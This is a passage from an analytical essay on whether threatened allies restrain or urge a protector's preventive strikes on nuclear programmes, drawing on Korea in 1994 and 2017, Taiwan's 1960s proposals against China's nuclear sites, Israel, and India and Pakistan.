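| Luck, 1994 | Full-scale war | Deaths | Up to 1 million |
| Nautilus, 2012 | First day of bombardment | Deaths | About 64,000 |
| Congressional Research Service, 2017 | First days of a conventional war | Deaths | 30,000–300,000 |
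| RAND, 2020 | Five attacks lasting up to an hour | Killed and wounded | About 4,500 to more than 200,000 |

*Lost Seoul?* is at the lower end of the damage estimates in this debate and usefully corrects the idea that North Korea could flatten the city within hours. It does not show that a strike in 1994 would have been safe, because it covers only artillery and leaves out the effects of an invasion and of any chemical or nuclear weapons. Perry recalled Luck's advice that one or two North Korean nuclear bombs might "add to the carnage" without changing who won.

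A government deciding whether to oppose a strike may care more about the chance of a full war than about the exact effect of the artillery. Suppose, with invented probabilities, that a strike had a 0.3 chance of bringing one day of bombardment and a separate 0.1 chance of bringing a full war. Using Cavazos's estimate of 64,000 deaths for the bombardment and Luck's estimate of a million for the war, the expected toll would be 19,200 plus 100,000 deaths. Halving the artillery estimate would reduce that total by about 8 percent, while halving the chance of war would reduce it by about 42 percent.

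American officials disagreed about that chance. The former official PBS interviewed thought Washington could have warned North Korea in advance that attacking the South would end its regime, then left it to decide whether to retaliate. Gallucci feared that North Korea might risk a war whose outcome was uncertain rather than make enormous concessions, or that the two sides might stumble into war by mistake. Washington could find out whether the former official was right only by bombing Yongbyon, and if the official was wrong, most of the dead would be Korean.

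## The view that the protector decides: Seoul's claim to a veto in 2017

Kim Young-sam said years afterwards that he had talked Clinton out of bombing Yongbyon. Moon Jae-in made his claim during a crisis, in August 2017, three months after becoming South Korea's president. He announced that no country could attack North Korea without South Korea's consent, and that President Trump had promised to seek it.

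John Bolton, a former American ambassador to the United Nations, argued in August 2017 that the United States should ask for South Korea's agreement first but did not need it. No other country, however close an ally, "can veto an action to protect Americans", he wrote in an article republished by the Gatestone Institute, which he chaired. On this view, an ally may object, but a protector that believes its own cities are in danger will put them first, and it has enough aircraft, ships and submarines to act alone.

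### Missiles that could reach America

In 1994 North Korea could not hit an American city. In July 2017 it launched its first two intercontinental ballistic missiles, and both flights succeeded, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., North Korea Jockey Over Missile Tests*. That November, the Congressional Research Service's *The North Korean Nuclear Challenge* reported that North Korea might be one technical step away from a credible nuclear threat to the continental United States. It still had to show that a warhead could survive re-entering the atmosphere. According to some estimates, it could do so by 2018.

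General Joseph Dunford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said in Beijing on 17 August that a military solution would be "horrific". But he called it "unimaginable" to let Kim Jong Un, the North Korean leader, build nuclear missiles that could threaten the United States (Stars and Stripes, *No plans to dial back joint US-South Korean war games, Dunford says*, 2017).

Senator Lindsey Graham was blunter about who would die. He told NBC on 1 August that any war to stop Kim would take place "over there", and that "If thousands die, they're going to die over there." According to NBC New York's *Sen. Lindsey Graham*, he said Trump had told him this to his face. Graham added that China ought to believe Trump and act, so he may have repeated the remark partly to put pressure on Beijing. But he held to the reasoning in December, when he put the chance of an American attack at 30 percent and said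 he was willing to risk hundreds of thousands of lives because millions would be at risk otherwise (Government Executive's *Lindsey Graham* (2017)).

The missile could change the protector's decision, as the invented units of loss from the opening example show. Suppose the protector would lose 300 units instead of 100 if the programme succeeded, because the weapon could reach its own cities. Its expected gain from a strike rises from 30 to 90. A protector that counted the neighbour's losses as its own held back when the neighbour stood to lose 120 units, because the joint loss of 65 exceeded the joint gain of 60. With the higher stake, the joint gain rises to 120, which exceeds the joint loss, so the same protector strikes.

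Once the missile works, though, the protector has a new reason for restraint. If the protector would lose 300 units from retaliation instead of 10, the strike stops being worthwhile once the chance of retaliation passes 0.3. An article in War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, quotes one assessment that North Korea could already make a nuclear warhead small and sturdy enough for a long-range missile. If that was correct, its author warned, a preventive attack was almost certain to bring a missile attack on the United States.

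Bolton's argument is therefore most persuasive during the short period when the protector expects the missile but does not yet face it. American experts disagreed in 2017 about whether that period had ended.

### Moon's claim and Washington's answer

The promise Moon described seems to have begun with a 40-minute phone call on 11 August between his national security adviser and Trump's, H. R. McMaster. Trump had by then threatened North Korea with "fire and fury", and North Korea had threatened the waters around Guam. After the call, Seoul told its public that the White House had agreed to do nothing on the peninsula that would catch South Korea off guard (Choe, 2017, *South Korea Says U.S. Promises Coordination in Standoff With North*), a promise the United States could keep by giving a day's notice.

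Four days later Moon made a much larger claim in *Address by President Moon Jae-in on the 72nd Anniversary of Liberation* (2017), declaring that only South Korea could decide on military action on the Korean Peninsula and that no country could take it without South Korea's consent. He stated this as a principle and did not mention any American promise. He also said that his position on a peaceful solution was no different from Washington's.

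At a press conference on 17 August, Moon said that Trump had accepted the principle. English accounts of his words differ. VOA's *South Korea* (2017) quotes him as saying that the Americans had promised to "fully discuss it with us and get our consent". The New York Times' *South Korea Says Trump Will Seek Its Consent for Any Strike* (2017) also quotes him as calling this "a firm agreement". Lee's *Moon says U.S. will not take military option against N. Korea* (2017) opens with the same claim about consent but quotes him as saying only that Trump had agreed to *discuss* any option. The word "veto" came from Jung's report for the news agency AFP, *There will be no war on Korean peninsula* (2017), which said that Seoul "effectively had a veto".

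Moon said that military action on the peninsula needed South Korea's consent but action elsewhere did not, though he was confident Washington would consult him first if such action might raise tension between the Koreas. Shooting down a missile over the Pacific would presumably be exempt. Bombing Yongbyon from Guam would need consent because the bombs would land in Korea, but Moon's practical power to prevent an attack depended on where it was launched.

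Washington's public answer was friendly but fell short of accepting a veto. Dunford said the same day that any military action on the peninsula "would be in consultation with our allies, there's no question about that". Consultation would still allow Washington to hear Seoul's objection and go ahead, though Stars and Stripes presented the statement as agreement with Moon. By the end of the month Moon's own officials were using similar language. One of them told reporters in Washington on 28 August that the United States had clearly promised to consult closely in advance, and that it would reflect South Korea's views "in a significant way" (Lee (2017), in *U.S. promises to consult S. Korea before any military action*). This wording suggests that the official did not believe Seoul held a veto.

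Moon may have misunderstood the promise, or he may have overstated it on purpose to calm a frightened public. John Delury, a professor at Yonsei University in Seoul, told VOA that Moon did not want to reveal a gap with the United States, even while Trump talked about options that most South Koreans would hate. By claiming that Trump had already agreed, Moon could oppose a strike without criticising his ally. He also made it awkward for Trump to disagree, because Trump would then have been telling South Koreans that the United States might start a war on their soil without asking them.

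South Korean officials had earlier reasons to doubt that the United States would consult them. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush decided to withdraw American nuclear weapons from South Korea. He did not mention it when he met President Roh Tae Woo that month, although a Pentagon official had secretly told Roh's adviser. *Engaging North Korea* (Wampler, 2017) describes a cable in which the adviser remarked caustically that a lack of consultation was "nothing new" for Seoul. The United States owned the weapons and could remove them without South Korea's permission. Those who thought Trump could bomb Yongbyon without Seoul's permission made much the same argument.

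### The treaty and the chain of command

Moon's legal case depends mainly on the Mutual Defense Treaty of 1953, which the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-South Korea Alliance* (2026) reprints in full. In Article II, the two countries promise to consult whenever either thinks an external armed attack threatens one of them, and to take suitable measures "in consultation and agreement" to implement the treaty. Read generously, this makes any military response to North Korea a joint decision, but the promise covers only measures that implement the treaty, whose purpose is defence against attack. A US president who ordered a strike to protect American cities could say he was exercising his country's right of self-defence, not implementing the treaty.

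Article IV gives Seoul a better argument. It allows the United States to place forces "in and about" South Korean territory "as determined by mutual agreement". South Korea can argue that this agreement must cover what those forces do as well as where they are based, and that US aircraft therefore could not take off from South Korea to bomb the North without Seoul's approval. The argument does not cover bombers based on Guam, and it is less clear whether it covers an aircraft carrier just off the Korean coast.

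Other parts of the treaty would help South Korea stay out of an American attack but would not let it stop one. When the US Senate approved the treaty, it recorded its understanding that neither country has to help the other except against an external armed attack, so Seoul would have no duty to join an American first strike. If North Korea then fired at Guam, Washington might ask for help under Article III, which covers attacks on either country's territory in the Pacific, and Seoul could reply that the Americans had started the war. Article I commits both countries to avoid force inconsistent with the purposes of the United Nations. South Korea could call a preventive strike a breach of that article, but the treaty has no procedure for blocking one. Either country can leave the treaty on a year's notice.

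The rules on wartime command give Seoul a share in running a joint war. The Combined Forces Command, under an American general with a South Korean deputy, would lead both countries' troops. Political leaders in both capitals would have to activate it and assign forces to it, and it takes its guidance from a joint military committee. But American troops in South Korea also belong to U.S. Forces Korea, a purely American headquarters that reports through the American regional command to the secretary of defense. One general heads both, so Washington could give him an order as the American commander without the joint command ever discussing it.

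This may explain why commentators contradicted each other in August 2017. A post on the DefenceTalk forum quotes one who said that, under existing protocols, both presidents had to approve military action. That fairly describes a war under the joint command. The post also cites analysts who thought Seoul could do little if Trump ordered a strike in the name of protecting the American homeland, which fairly describes an attack by American forces outside that command.

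Putting a South Korean general at the head of the joint command would not have given Moon a veto either, because the plan was for each country to keep command authority over its own troops. The two governments agreed on this change in 2007 but had still not carried it out in March 2026.

In 2006 Washington also said it respected South Korea's position that the country should not be drawn into a regional conflict against the will of its people. The two governments had in mind American troops leaving Korea to fight elsewhere, perhaps over Taiwan. The assurance would do little to protect South Korea if the United States struck North Korea, because Pyongyang would decide whether the South was involved.

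### What an ally can refuse, and the ways round it

With so weak a legal claim, South Korea's influence depended on what it could withhold.

| What the ally can refuse | How the protector can manage | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Troops | Attack only from the air and sea, or by cyber operation | Fighting the ground war that may follow |
| Bases, ports and airspace | Long-range bombers, carriers and submarines | Keeping up a long campaign |
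| Help with evacuation | Leave civilians where they are | Protecting them from retaliation |
| Political support | Strike without warning and explain later | Making the threat of further strikes believable |

Bases are the easiest of these to replace, at least for a single attack. American B-1B bombers were already flying over the peninsula from Guam. In 2006 William Perry and Ashton Carter, who had prepared the Yongbyon plan in 1994, urged President George W. Bush to destroy a North Korean long-range missile on its launch pad before a test flight. They suggested firing a cruise missile from a submarine, which would have needed nothing from Seoul. They thought an all-out North Korean response unlikely and, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Save Preemption for Imminent North Korean Attack*, recommended the strike despite strong South Korean opposition.

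Bolton put cyber operations and sabotage at the low end of his options. They need even less from the ally, which might not know about them until they were over. They may also do less damage, and the target can still respond with artillery.

Troops are much harder to replace. Bolton accepted that any attack endangered Seoul and that the United States would have to destroy as much of North Korea's power to retaliate as it could at the same time. That would mean finding and hitting a great many guns and launchers near the border, a far larger operation than destroying a reactor. His most ambitious option was to kill the North Korean leadership and then send in ground forces from South Korea, which would be almost impossible if South Korea refused. The United States would therefore need more South Korean help the more it tried to protect Seoul from retaliation.

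Seven bases in Japan are already assigned to supply an international force in a Korean war, so Japan could replace some of South Korea's bases. But Japan is also within range of North Korean missiles and would have its own reasons to refuse.

Evacuation poses a similar problem. The Congressional Research Service estimated that between 100,000 and 500,000 American soldiers and citizens were in South Korea in 2017. Moving them out would require the use of South Korean airports, ports and roads, and North Korea would notice. A president could keep the attack secret by leaving them in place, but that would expose them to the same shelling as everyone else in Seoul.

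In *Unpacking a US Decision to Use Force Against North Korea* (2018), the political scientist Robert Jervis considered whether Washington would consult its allies before using force. He expected South Korea, and probably Japan, to object if it did, and he thought consultation would make secrecy much harder to keep. A leak would at least make the American threat more believable, but if the allies publicly called for restraint, they would undercut the threat and make it diplomatically more damaging to carry out.

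Jervis's argument about repeated strikes explains why allied opposition matters. A limited attack works only if the target believes more will follow should it rebuild or hit back. If the first strike causes an uproar among allies, the target may conclude there will be no second. Jervis thought North Korea could encourage such an uproar with a small chemical attack on Seoul, which might split South Korea from the United States without provoking an unlimited American response. He also saw that allied opposition could make the threat of further strikes more believable, since a president who struck despite it would show how much he was willing to sacrifice. He expected the allies to forgive the United States if the strike succeeded.

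### Turkey's refusal in 2003

*Access Granted* (2016), a RAND study by Stacie Pettyjohn and Jennifer Kavanagh, examined political challenges to America's overseas bases from 1945 to 2014. It found that outright refusals were the exception when Washington wanted to use foreign territory for an operation. This partly supports the view that the protector decides, but a record of requests can make host governments look more willing than they are. American planners may not ask a government they expect to refuse, and they may change an operation in advance to suit a reluctant one.

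The Turkish parliament did refuse a US request, on 1 March 2003, to send about 62,000 troops through Turkey to invade Iraq from the north. Members voted 264 to 250 in favour of the motion, but 19 abstained, so it fell just short of the required majority of those present. The government had supported the motion, and Turkey gave up a very large American aid package when it failed.

American commanders had to send the ships carrying the 4th Infantry Division's equipment, which had been waiting off the Turkish coast, to Kuwait, so the division missed the start of the war. The invasion went ahead on 20 March, mainly from Kuwait. Turkey opened its airspace to American aircraft, and about a thousand paratroopers landed in northern Iraq on 26 March to open a much smaller northern front than planned.

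Turkey's vote thus deprived the United States of a division's worth of force in northern Iraq for several weeks, but it did not stop the war. Washington had already decided to invade, and Kuwait was willing to be the main base. A president determined to bomb Yongbyon might have been just as hard to stop. For a ground war in Korea, however, the United States would have had no other country to invade from, because South Korea was the only friendly country with a land border with the North.

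### The "bloody nose"

A small strike would need the least help from South Korea, and by the winter of 2017–18 reports suggested that the White House was considering one. This "bloody nose" strike, as journalists called it, was meant to hit a target such as a missile site hard enough to frighten Kim but not so hard that he would start a war.

On 18 September, reporters asked Jim Mattis, the defence secretary, whether the United States had any military option that would not put Seoul at grave risk. He answered, "Yes, there are", but would not give details (The Korea Post). Axios (2017) doubted that any plan could remove the artillery threat completely. It also quoted him as saying that there were many options "in concert with our allies", which does not sound like a plan to act without them. He may have had a real plan, or he may only have wanted Kim to think so.

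Victor Cha, a Korea specialist whom the administration had chosen as ambassador to Seoul, argued against the strike. He agreed that North Korea, if nobody stopped it, would build nuclear missiles to threaten the United States (Cha 2018, *Giving North Korea a 'Bloody Nose' Carries a Huge Risk to Americans*). But he thought the case for a limited strike contradicted itself, because its supporters believed Kim was too reckless for ordinary deterrence to work, yet relied on him to be sensible enough not to retaliate after an attack.

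Cha also pointed out that about as many Americans lived in South Korea as in a medium-sized American city such as Pittsburgh or Cincinnati, a comparison quoted in The Week's *Ambassador candidate dropped by Trump administration warns against preventive strikes*. This answered the idea that the deaths would all be "over there". Cha was writing for Americans, and his argument suggests that he expected them to care most about American deaths, though it does not prove that Korean lives counted for little in Washington.

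The administration dropped Cha's nomination, reportedly because of his objection. If that was the reason, some people in the White House took the option seriously enough to want an ambassador who would not oppose it. Brookings' *Ex-CIA analysts explain why a bloody nose policy on North Korea would backfire* described the peninsula as closer to war than at any time since 1994.

White House officials called the reports exaggerated. In late February they and their allies said that any attack would be overwhelming. Rogin (2018) was not reassured by this in *An attack on North Korea would be massive — and massively stupid*. An attack on that scale would also have needed much more from South Korea, because the United States would have had to assume Kim would fight back with everything he had.

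### Why no strike came

Moon objected and the United States did not attack, but this does not show that he had a practical veto. Trump may never have decided to strike, in which case there was nothing to veto. Moon himself thought this was likely. He said on 17 August that Trump was trying to put pressure on North Korea and did not necessarily intend to use force.

Public statements by American officials fit that interpretation. Mattis and the secretary of state, Rex Tillerson, described a policy of diplomatic and economic pressure in *We're Holding Pyongyang to Account* (2017). According to U.S. Pacific Command, Dunford told Chinese commanders that the Pentagon was preparing military options in case the pressure failed. Officials about to attack might have said the same things, so these statements don't settle the question. Most of the internal records that could show how close Trump came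 to ordering a strike, and whether Seoul's objection affected him, are still secret.

Moon may have had more influence through diplomacy than through his claim to a veto. In his speech of 15 August he had invited North Korea to treat the following February's Winter Olympics in PyeongChang as a chance for talks. North Korea sent a team, the two Koreas began negotiating, and in June 2018 Trump met Kim Jong Un in Singapore. Bolton, who had become national security adviser two months earlier, still believed in striking, but Trump preferred to negotiate. An ally that cannot forbid an attack may still be able to offer its protector an alternative. This one also depended on Kim, who accepted the invitation only after testing another intercontinental missile in November.

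South Korea's exposure to retaliation influenced American opinion whether or not Seoul had a say in the decision. Steve Bannon ruled out a military solution because of it. Perry, who had urged a strike in 2006, wrote in 2017 that he would not recommend one "because of the very great risk for South Korea". By then North Korea had gone from untested nuclear devices to a nuclear arsenal, but Seoul had gained no new right to refuse a strike.

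## The view that the most threatened states want the strike: Taiwan, Israel and India

A country close enough to suffer retaliation for a strike is usually also close enough to be the finished weapon's first target. A new nuclear power tends to start with bombs on aircraft or short-range missiles, so it can hit a neighbour years before it can hit the neighbour's distant protector. The protector can therefore wait and rely on deterrence, while the neighbour has to trust that the protector would risk its own cities to avenge cities already destroyed. Waiting also makes the enemy more dangerous, because it would have to retaliate without nuclear weapons today but might have them in ten years.

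On this reasoning, the most exposed government should be the first to ask for a strike and willing to supply troops or take the blame to get one. Taiwan offered both in the 1960s, when China was building its first bomb. Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalist government had fled to the island in 1949 after losing the Chinese civil war. It still claimed to be the government of all China and relied on the United States for defence.

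### Taiwan's offer to attack China's nuclear sites

President Kennedy was already looking for a way to stop the Chinese programme. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) traces the American debate through declassified records and quotes the head of the US arms control agency, who had heard Kennedy wonder aloud about sending an "anonymous airplane" to destroy the Chinese plants. In July 1963 Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet Union would act against the programme or accept American action. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, was not interested. At the end of the month a Pentagon official secretly asked the military chiefs to plan an attack with conventional weapons.

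Chiang Ching-kuo, Chiang Kai-shek's son and security chief, came to Washington that September at the invitation of CIA director John McCone. On the 10th he met McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser. According to the State Department's *Draft Minutes*, he said that Taiwan had located missile sites and atomic installations on the mainland and wanted to work with the United States to remove them. He said his government would take full political responsibility and expected only transport and technical help.

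Washington wanted the plants gone but did not want to start a war. Taipei offered to do the fighting and take the blame, which would also have made Taiwan the obvious place for China to retaliate.

Bundy replied that the United States was very interested in anything that might delay China's nuclear growth. But he warned that a major attack on the mainland, with the Americans playing a dominant part, could drive China and the Soviet Union back together. Taiwan's small raids of the previous two or three years had achieved little, and he doubted that bigger ones would do better.

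Kennedy was sceptical too when he met Chiang the next day. He asked whether 300 to 500 men could fly to a site as distant as Baotou, in northern China, or whether the Chinese would shoot down their planes. Chiang answered that CIA officials had called it feasible the day before. Kennedy wanted no repeat of the Bay of Pigs, the failed 1961 landing by CIA-trained Cuban exiles, and asked for better intelligence about the mainland first.

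McCone and Chiang then agreed to set up a group to study raids by Nationalist teams. The top leaders of both governments would have to approve any operation. Taipei therefore formally had the kind of veto that Moon Jae-in claimed for Seoul in 2017, but only over attacks by its own teams.

The visit did affect American planning for how to attack. Burr and Richelson find that CIA and Pentagon officials then turned towards covert and paramilitary options, including a commando raid from Taiwan. That autumn the Americans directed a Nationalist attempt to fly a U-2 spy plane over Baotou with an infrared camera, to learn whether the suspected plutonium reactor there was running and therefore too dangerous to attack. The attempt failed, and Washington had still not decided whether to attack.

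### Why Washington declined

Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, supplied much of the case against a strike. In October 1963 he argued that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of military power in Asia, because China would remain far more vulnerable to American weapons than the United States was to Chinese ones. He expected this vulnerability to make China cautious. In April 1964 he examined four ways of attacking the nuclear sites and found a problem with each.

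| Method | Johnson's objection |
|---|---|
| American air attack with conventional bombs | Complete destruction would take too many sorties |
| Air attack by Taiwan | Taiwan lacked the aircraft, and the United States could not hide its help |
| Ground attack by agents inside China | There were no such agents |
| Air drop of a 100-man Taiwanese sabotage team | It could badly damage a plant but not destroy it |

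Johnson thought that even a successful attack would gain only four or five years, after which China might have rebuilt underground. He also warned that China might retaliate against Taiwan, which would put Washington in a very difficult position. So in Washington the danger to Taiwan was a reason against the strike, even though Taiwan was asking for one. In the published summary of his talk with Bundy, Chiang Ching-kuo agrees that no action should risk war but expresses no fear of an attack on the island.

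By September 1964 Lyndon Johnson had succeeded Kennedy, and satellite photographs showed a test site nearly ready at Lop Nur, in western China. On the 15th, Johnson's senior advisers decided that it would be better to let the test happen than to attack unprovoked and alone, and he agreed. They still hoped for joint action with the Soviet Union, but ten days later the Soviet ambassador made it clear to Bundy that Moscow took a Chinese bomb for granted. When a senior CIA official raised the subject of attacking the sites that month, White House staff told him "to keep his mouth shut". Johnson was running as the candidate of peace in an election seven weeks away, though Burr and Richelson doubt that this alone decided the matter. He was also determined to avoid a war with China over Vietnam.

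China exploded its first bomb on 16 October. American scientists expected to find plutonium in the debris but found enriched uranium. A plant at Lanzhou, which Robert Johnson had believed to be incomplete, had produced its first weapons-grade uranium in January. Even a completely successful raid on Baotou alone would have left that plant running.

### "We are the target"

Chiang Kai-shek had played down forecasts of an early test, including those of his own intelligence service, and the explosion shocked him. A week later Ray Cline, a senior CIA official who had once run its Taiwan station, flew to Taipei to calm him. According to a report of the meetings, published alongside the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record*, the foreign minister said the ordinary man in Taipei worried that three small bombs could destroy Keelung, Taipei and Kaohsiung. The minister added that American retaliation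 would be little comfort to that man once he was dead.

Chiang was more emotional, and the American assurances left him "unconsoled". He said that China could already carry its bombs in its existing aircraft and that "we are the target". He believed that European allies would keep the United States from using nuclear weapons on Taiwan's behalf, and that help would be useless once his government had been destroyed.

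American censors have withheld two lines in which Chiang explained what a real friend would do. A US embassy cable about the same meeting probably contains what they withheld. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (Burr and Richelson, 2001) summarises the cable as a challenge to the United States to give Taiwan the means to destroy China's nuclear installations.

His wife took up the request at a dinner in Washington in September 1965. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records her telling Secretary of State Dean Rusk and Defence Secretary Robert McNamara that now was the time to destroy China's plants with conventional weapons. She compared the two powers to gunmen, one with fifty bullets and one with two, and said the second could still kill the first by shooting early. McNamara replied that he would never shoot if he knew it meant his own death,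 but she thought the Chinese leaders were too irrational to be deterred in that way.

Rusk then asked what China would do if somebody bombed the plants. Madame Chiang expected "a terrific uproar". Rusk expected China to send its enormous army across its borders, where the United States could not match it man for man and would have to use nuclear weapons. He thought the whole world would blame the Americans for starting a nuclear war. She answered that Chinese forces could not get far beyond their own territory, and that Taipei was not asking for American troops.

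In Washington that autumn, she said publicly that Taiwan would bomb the sites "if we had the tools", according to *Bombing China Recommended* (1965), a report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press. She added that the Soviet Union would not regret it. A *New York Daily News* editorial, reprinted by Taiwan Today, backed another of her ideas, sending Taiwanese pilots into China aboard American bombers.

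In this exchange the United States feared retaliation more than Taiwan did, whereas in 1994 South Korea, the frontline state, had dreaded it. Geography explains part of the difference. North Korean guons could hit Seoul from across a land border, but more than 100 kilometres of sea, controlled by the American navy, separated Taiwan from the Chinese army. China could shell the small islands that Taiwan held near the coast, as it had in 1958, but it had no easy way to invade Taiwan itself. The retaliation Rusk described would have fallen largely on other countries bordering China and on American soldiers sent to defend them. It was easier for Taiwan to ask for a strike because it was badly exposed to a future Chinese bomb but much less exposed to conventional retaliation.

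### Fear of the bomb or hope of a wider war

Chiang Kai-shek's hope of reconquering the mainland also gave him a reason to want conflict that had nothing to do with nuclear weapons. In 1962, well before the test, American diplomats were reporting serious preparations for an attack. The State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Republic of China* warns that the press campaign for an invasion was gaining momentum that Chiang might find hard to restrain. When a reporter asked Kennedy about the rumours in May 1963, he answered that the defence treaty required very close consultation first, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*.

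Chiang Ching-kuo's offer of September 1963 was part of this larger ambition. He proposed coastal raids and parachute drops that would grow in three stages, six months apart, to weaken and eventually overthrow the Communist government. The nuclear sites were only some of the targets. The CIA's *Notes for Mr. McCone* (1963) record that he went home understanding that Washington would not support any abrupt military move to recover the mainland.

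His father, Chiang Kai-shek, kept trying. In April 1964 Rusk told him that he could not establish himself on the mainland without large-scale help, involving American forces and possibly nuclear weapons, according to the State Department's *Excerpts from Secretary Rusk's Conversation with President Chiang Kai-shek*. In 1965 Chiang urged a landing on the coast of south China to cut supplies to Vietnam and begin the reconquest. According to an account in the State Department records, he thought it was now or never because the Soviet Union would stay out over its quarrel with Beijing and China did not yet have enough nuclear weapons to deter an invasion. By September the two governments were discussing a Taiwanese plan to seize five south-western provinces, according to another State Department *Memorandum of Conversation*.

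Taiwan's government also had a domestic reason to want a strike. In another report, Cline passed on a warning from Taipei that frustration over the loss of the mainland and a sense that American support was fading could lead to a military coup within two years. A raid on the nuclear plants would have shown restless officers that the government was still fighting.

However, Taipei's fear of the bomb was probably real. The worry about three bombs on three cities was specific and reasonable for a small, crowded island. In 1963 Chiang Ching-kuo passed on his father's promise not to invade for 18 months unless the mainland rebelled, in return for American help with covert operations. Madame Chiang's 1965 proposals were for air strikes on the plants, without a landing. The aims of stopping the bomb and returning to the mainland also supported each other, because a nuclear China would threaten the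 island and end any hope of return.

Washington could not separate Taipei's request for a strike from Chiang Kai-shek's wish for a war with Beijing, which weakened Taipei's case. A raid that China answered with force would have brought the United States closer to that war, so American officials had reason to fear entrapment even if the request was sincere. When Chiang Ching-kuo asked Bundy in September 1965 how Taiwan's forces could be useful without setting off a wider war, Bundy told him that American policy was to contain Beijing and avoid full-scale war (the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*).

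China's other neighbours did not join Chiang's appeal. Burr and Richelson describe the reaction across most of Asia as restrained, with some pride in an Asian achievement. Leaders in Japan considered building their own weapons, as did leaders in India, which had lost a border war to China in 1962. Both countries were also within reach of a future Chinese arsenal, but neither was seeking to reverse a defeat in a civil war, as Chiang was. China turned out to be a cautious nuclear power, and Burr and Richelson judge that an attack would have done far more harm than good. Chiang could not have known that in 1964, when the Chinese leader, Mao Zedong, had a reputation for speaking lightly of nuclear war.

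Taiwan is therefore good evidence that a threatened state may want a strike and offer to carry it out, but not that its wishes have much influence on the decision. Taipei pressed for a strike for two years, more energetically than Seoul ever objected to one, and Washington still made the decision.

### Israel and India, which had their own aircraft

Israel did not need to persuade a protector in 1981 because it could send its own bombers to Iraq from its own bases, and they crossed Jordanian and Saudi airspace without permission. Retaliation also looked bearable, since Iraq had no border with Israel and was already at war with Iran. Israel had little defence against ballistic missiles then, but Iraq had few means of hitting it. When Iraq did fire about 40 missiles at Israeli cities ten years later, they killed very few people directly. By June 2025, when Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites,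 the threat was much larger. Iranian missiles killed about 30 people in Israel, and the toll would have been far higher without interceptors, warning systems and shelters. An exposed state can act on its fear when it has the means to strike, when it can withstand retaliation, and when its leaders think the finished weapon could end the country, but Chiang fully met only the last of these conditions.

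India had aircraft that could reach Pakistan's uranium enrichment plant at Kahuta, near Islamabad, but it expected serious retaliation. The Israeli attack on Iraq had suggested a way to stop the enrichment. Press reports and later accounts by retired officials describe Indian planning for an air strike in the early 1980s and again around 1984. Most Indian records from the period remain closed, so it is hard to say how close Prime Minister Indira Gandhi came to ordering one. India also had no protector that would carry out the strike for it. The United States needed Pakistan as a route for arms to the Afghan resistance and was selling it F-16 fighters.

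Those aircraft gave Pakistan a way to retaliate in kind. The head of its atomic energy commission reportedly told his Indian counterpart in 1983 that if India attacked Kahuta, Pakistan would attack Trombay, India's main nuclear research centre. Trombay is in Bombay (now Mumbai), which then had more than eight million people.

The exchange would have been very uneven. An enrichment plant holds uranium, which is mainly a chemical hazard if a bomb scatters it. A running reactor also holds fission products, which are far more radioactive, and a direct hit could have spread them over one of India's largest cities. Pakistan did not need to match India's air force to deter it, because a few aircraft getting through to one target would have been enough.

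India did not strike, and fear for its own reactors was probably an important reason. Indian planners also had to consider the risk of a general war with Pakistan and the chance that Pakistan's programme would survive the loss of one plant.

In December 1985 Rajiv Gandhi, who had succeeded his mother, agreed with Pakistan's president, Zia ul-Haq, that neither country would attack the other's nuclear facilities. Their governments signed an agreement on 31 December 1988, and it came into force in January 1991. Each side promises not to undertake, encourage or take part in, directly or indirectly, any action meant to damage the other's nuclear installations. The two have exchanged lists of sites every January since 1992. The agreement doesn't provide for inspections, so each has to trust the other's list.

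The agreement bans encouraging an attack, as Taipei did in the 1960s, as well as carrying one out, as Israel did in 1981. If another country had offered to bomb Kahuta, India would have broken its promise by urging it on. A frontline state that feared being blamed for someone else's strike might want the same clause. In return for sparing that state, the target would get a promise that the state won't encourage a strike, much as in Schelling's account of assurance.

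India's restraint allowed Pakistan to finish its weapon, which it tested in May 1998, a few weeks after India's own tests that month. The agreement protected both programmes, including the one India had considered destroying. The Indian government seems to have disliked the prospect of a Pakistani bomb as much as this third view predicts, but the fear of retaliation stopped it from striking. India might have favoured a strike if a distant ally had been willing to carry it out while India stayed visibly uninvolved.

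### Attacks on nuclear programmes from 1941 to 2000

Fuhrmann and Kreps provide the best statistical support for the idea that threat matters more than fear of retaliation, though the number of cases is small. Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 on which states targeted nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann and Kreps compare pairs of countries, each consisting of a possible attacker and a country with a nuclear programme, to see what distinguishes the pairs in which an attack was seriously considered.

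An attack, or serious consideration of one, was more likely when the two countries had a history of violent conflict, when the country with the programme had a highly autocratic government, and when their foreign policies differed widely. The prospect of international condemnation deterred attackers no more than the prospect of retaliation did.

The coefficient for violent conflict is 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. This implies a 95 percent range of about 0.9 to 4.8, so the effect is fairly clearly positive, but its size is uncertain. In 2020 Fox and colleagues reran the original code on the original data and obtained the figure that Fuhrmann and Kreps had published. That rules out a calculation error but does not test whether other reasonable choices of data or method would give the same answer.

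India's case shows a problem with the finding about retaliation. A study that counts attacks and serious consideration together does not distinguish a government that planned a strike but abandoned it out of fear from one that carried it out. Fear of retaliation may do little to stop governments from considering a strike but much to stop them from ordering one. The effect on the decision to order a strike is difficult to test separately because there have been so few attacks.

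The three factors also don't explain why Taipei and Seoul differed. Both governments had fought a terrible war against the country with the programme, both faced a dictatorship, and neither shared its foreign policy. Yet in 1964 Chiang asked for a strike, while in 1994 South Korea's leaders dreaded the war that a strike could start. The two governments differed most obviously in the retaliation they expected and in what they hoped to gain from a war. Retaliation may therefore matter more to exposed allies than to the attackers in the data.

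Data on pairs of countries cannot settle that. In 1994 the pair is the United States and North Korea, which leaves out South Korea. If Kim Young-sam really talked Clinton out of bombing Yongbyon, the case would still appear only as an attack that Washington considered and did not carry out, just as it would if North Korean artillery had deterred Clinton. If an ally's known opposition kept its protector from ever considering a strike, the case would not be in the data at all.

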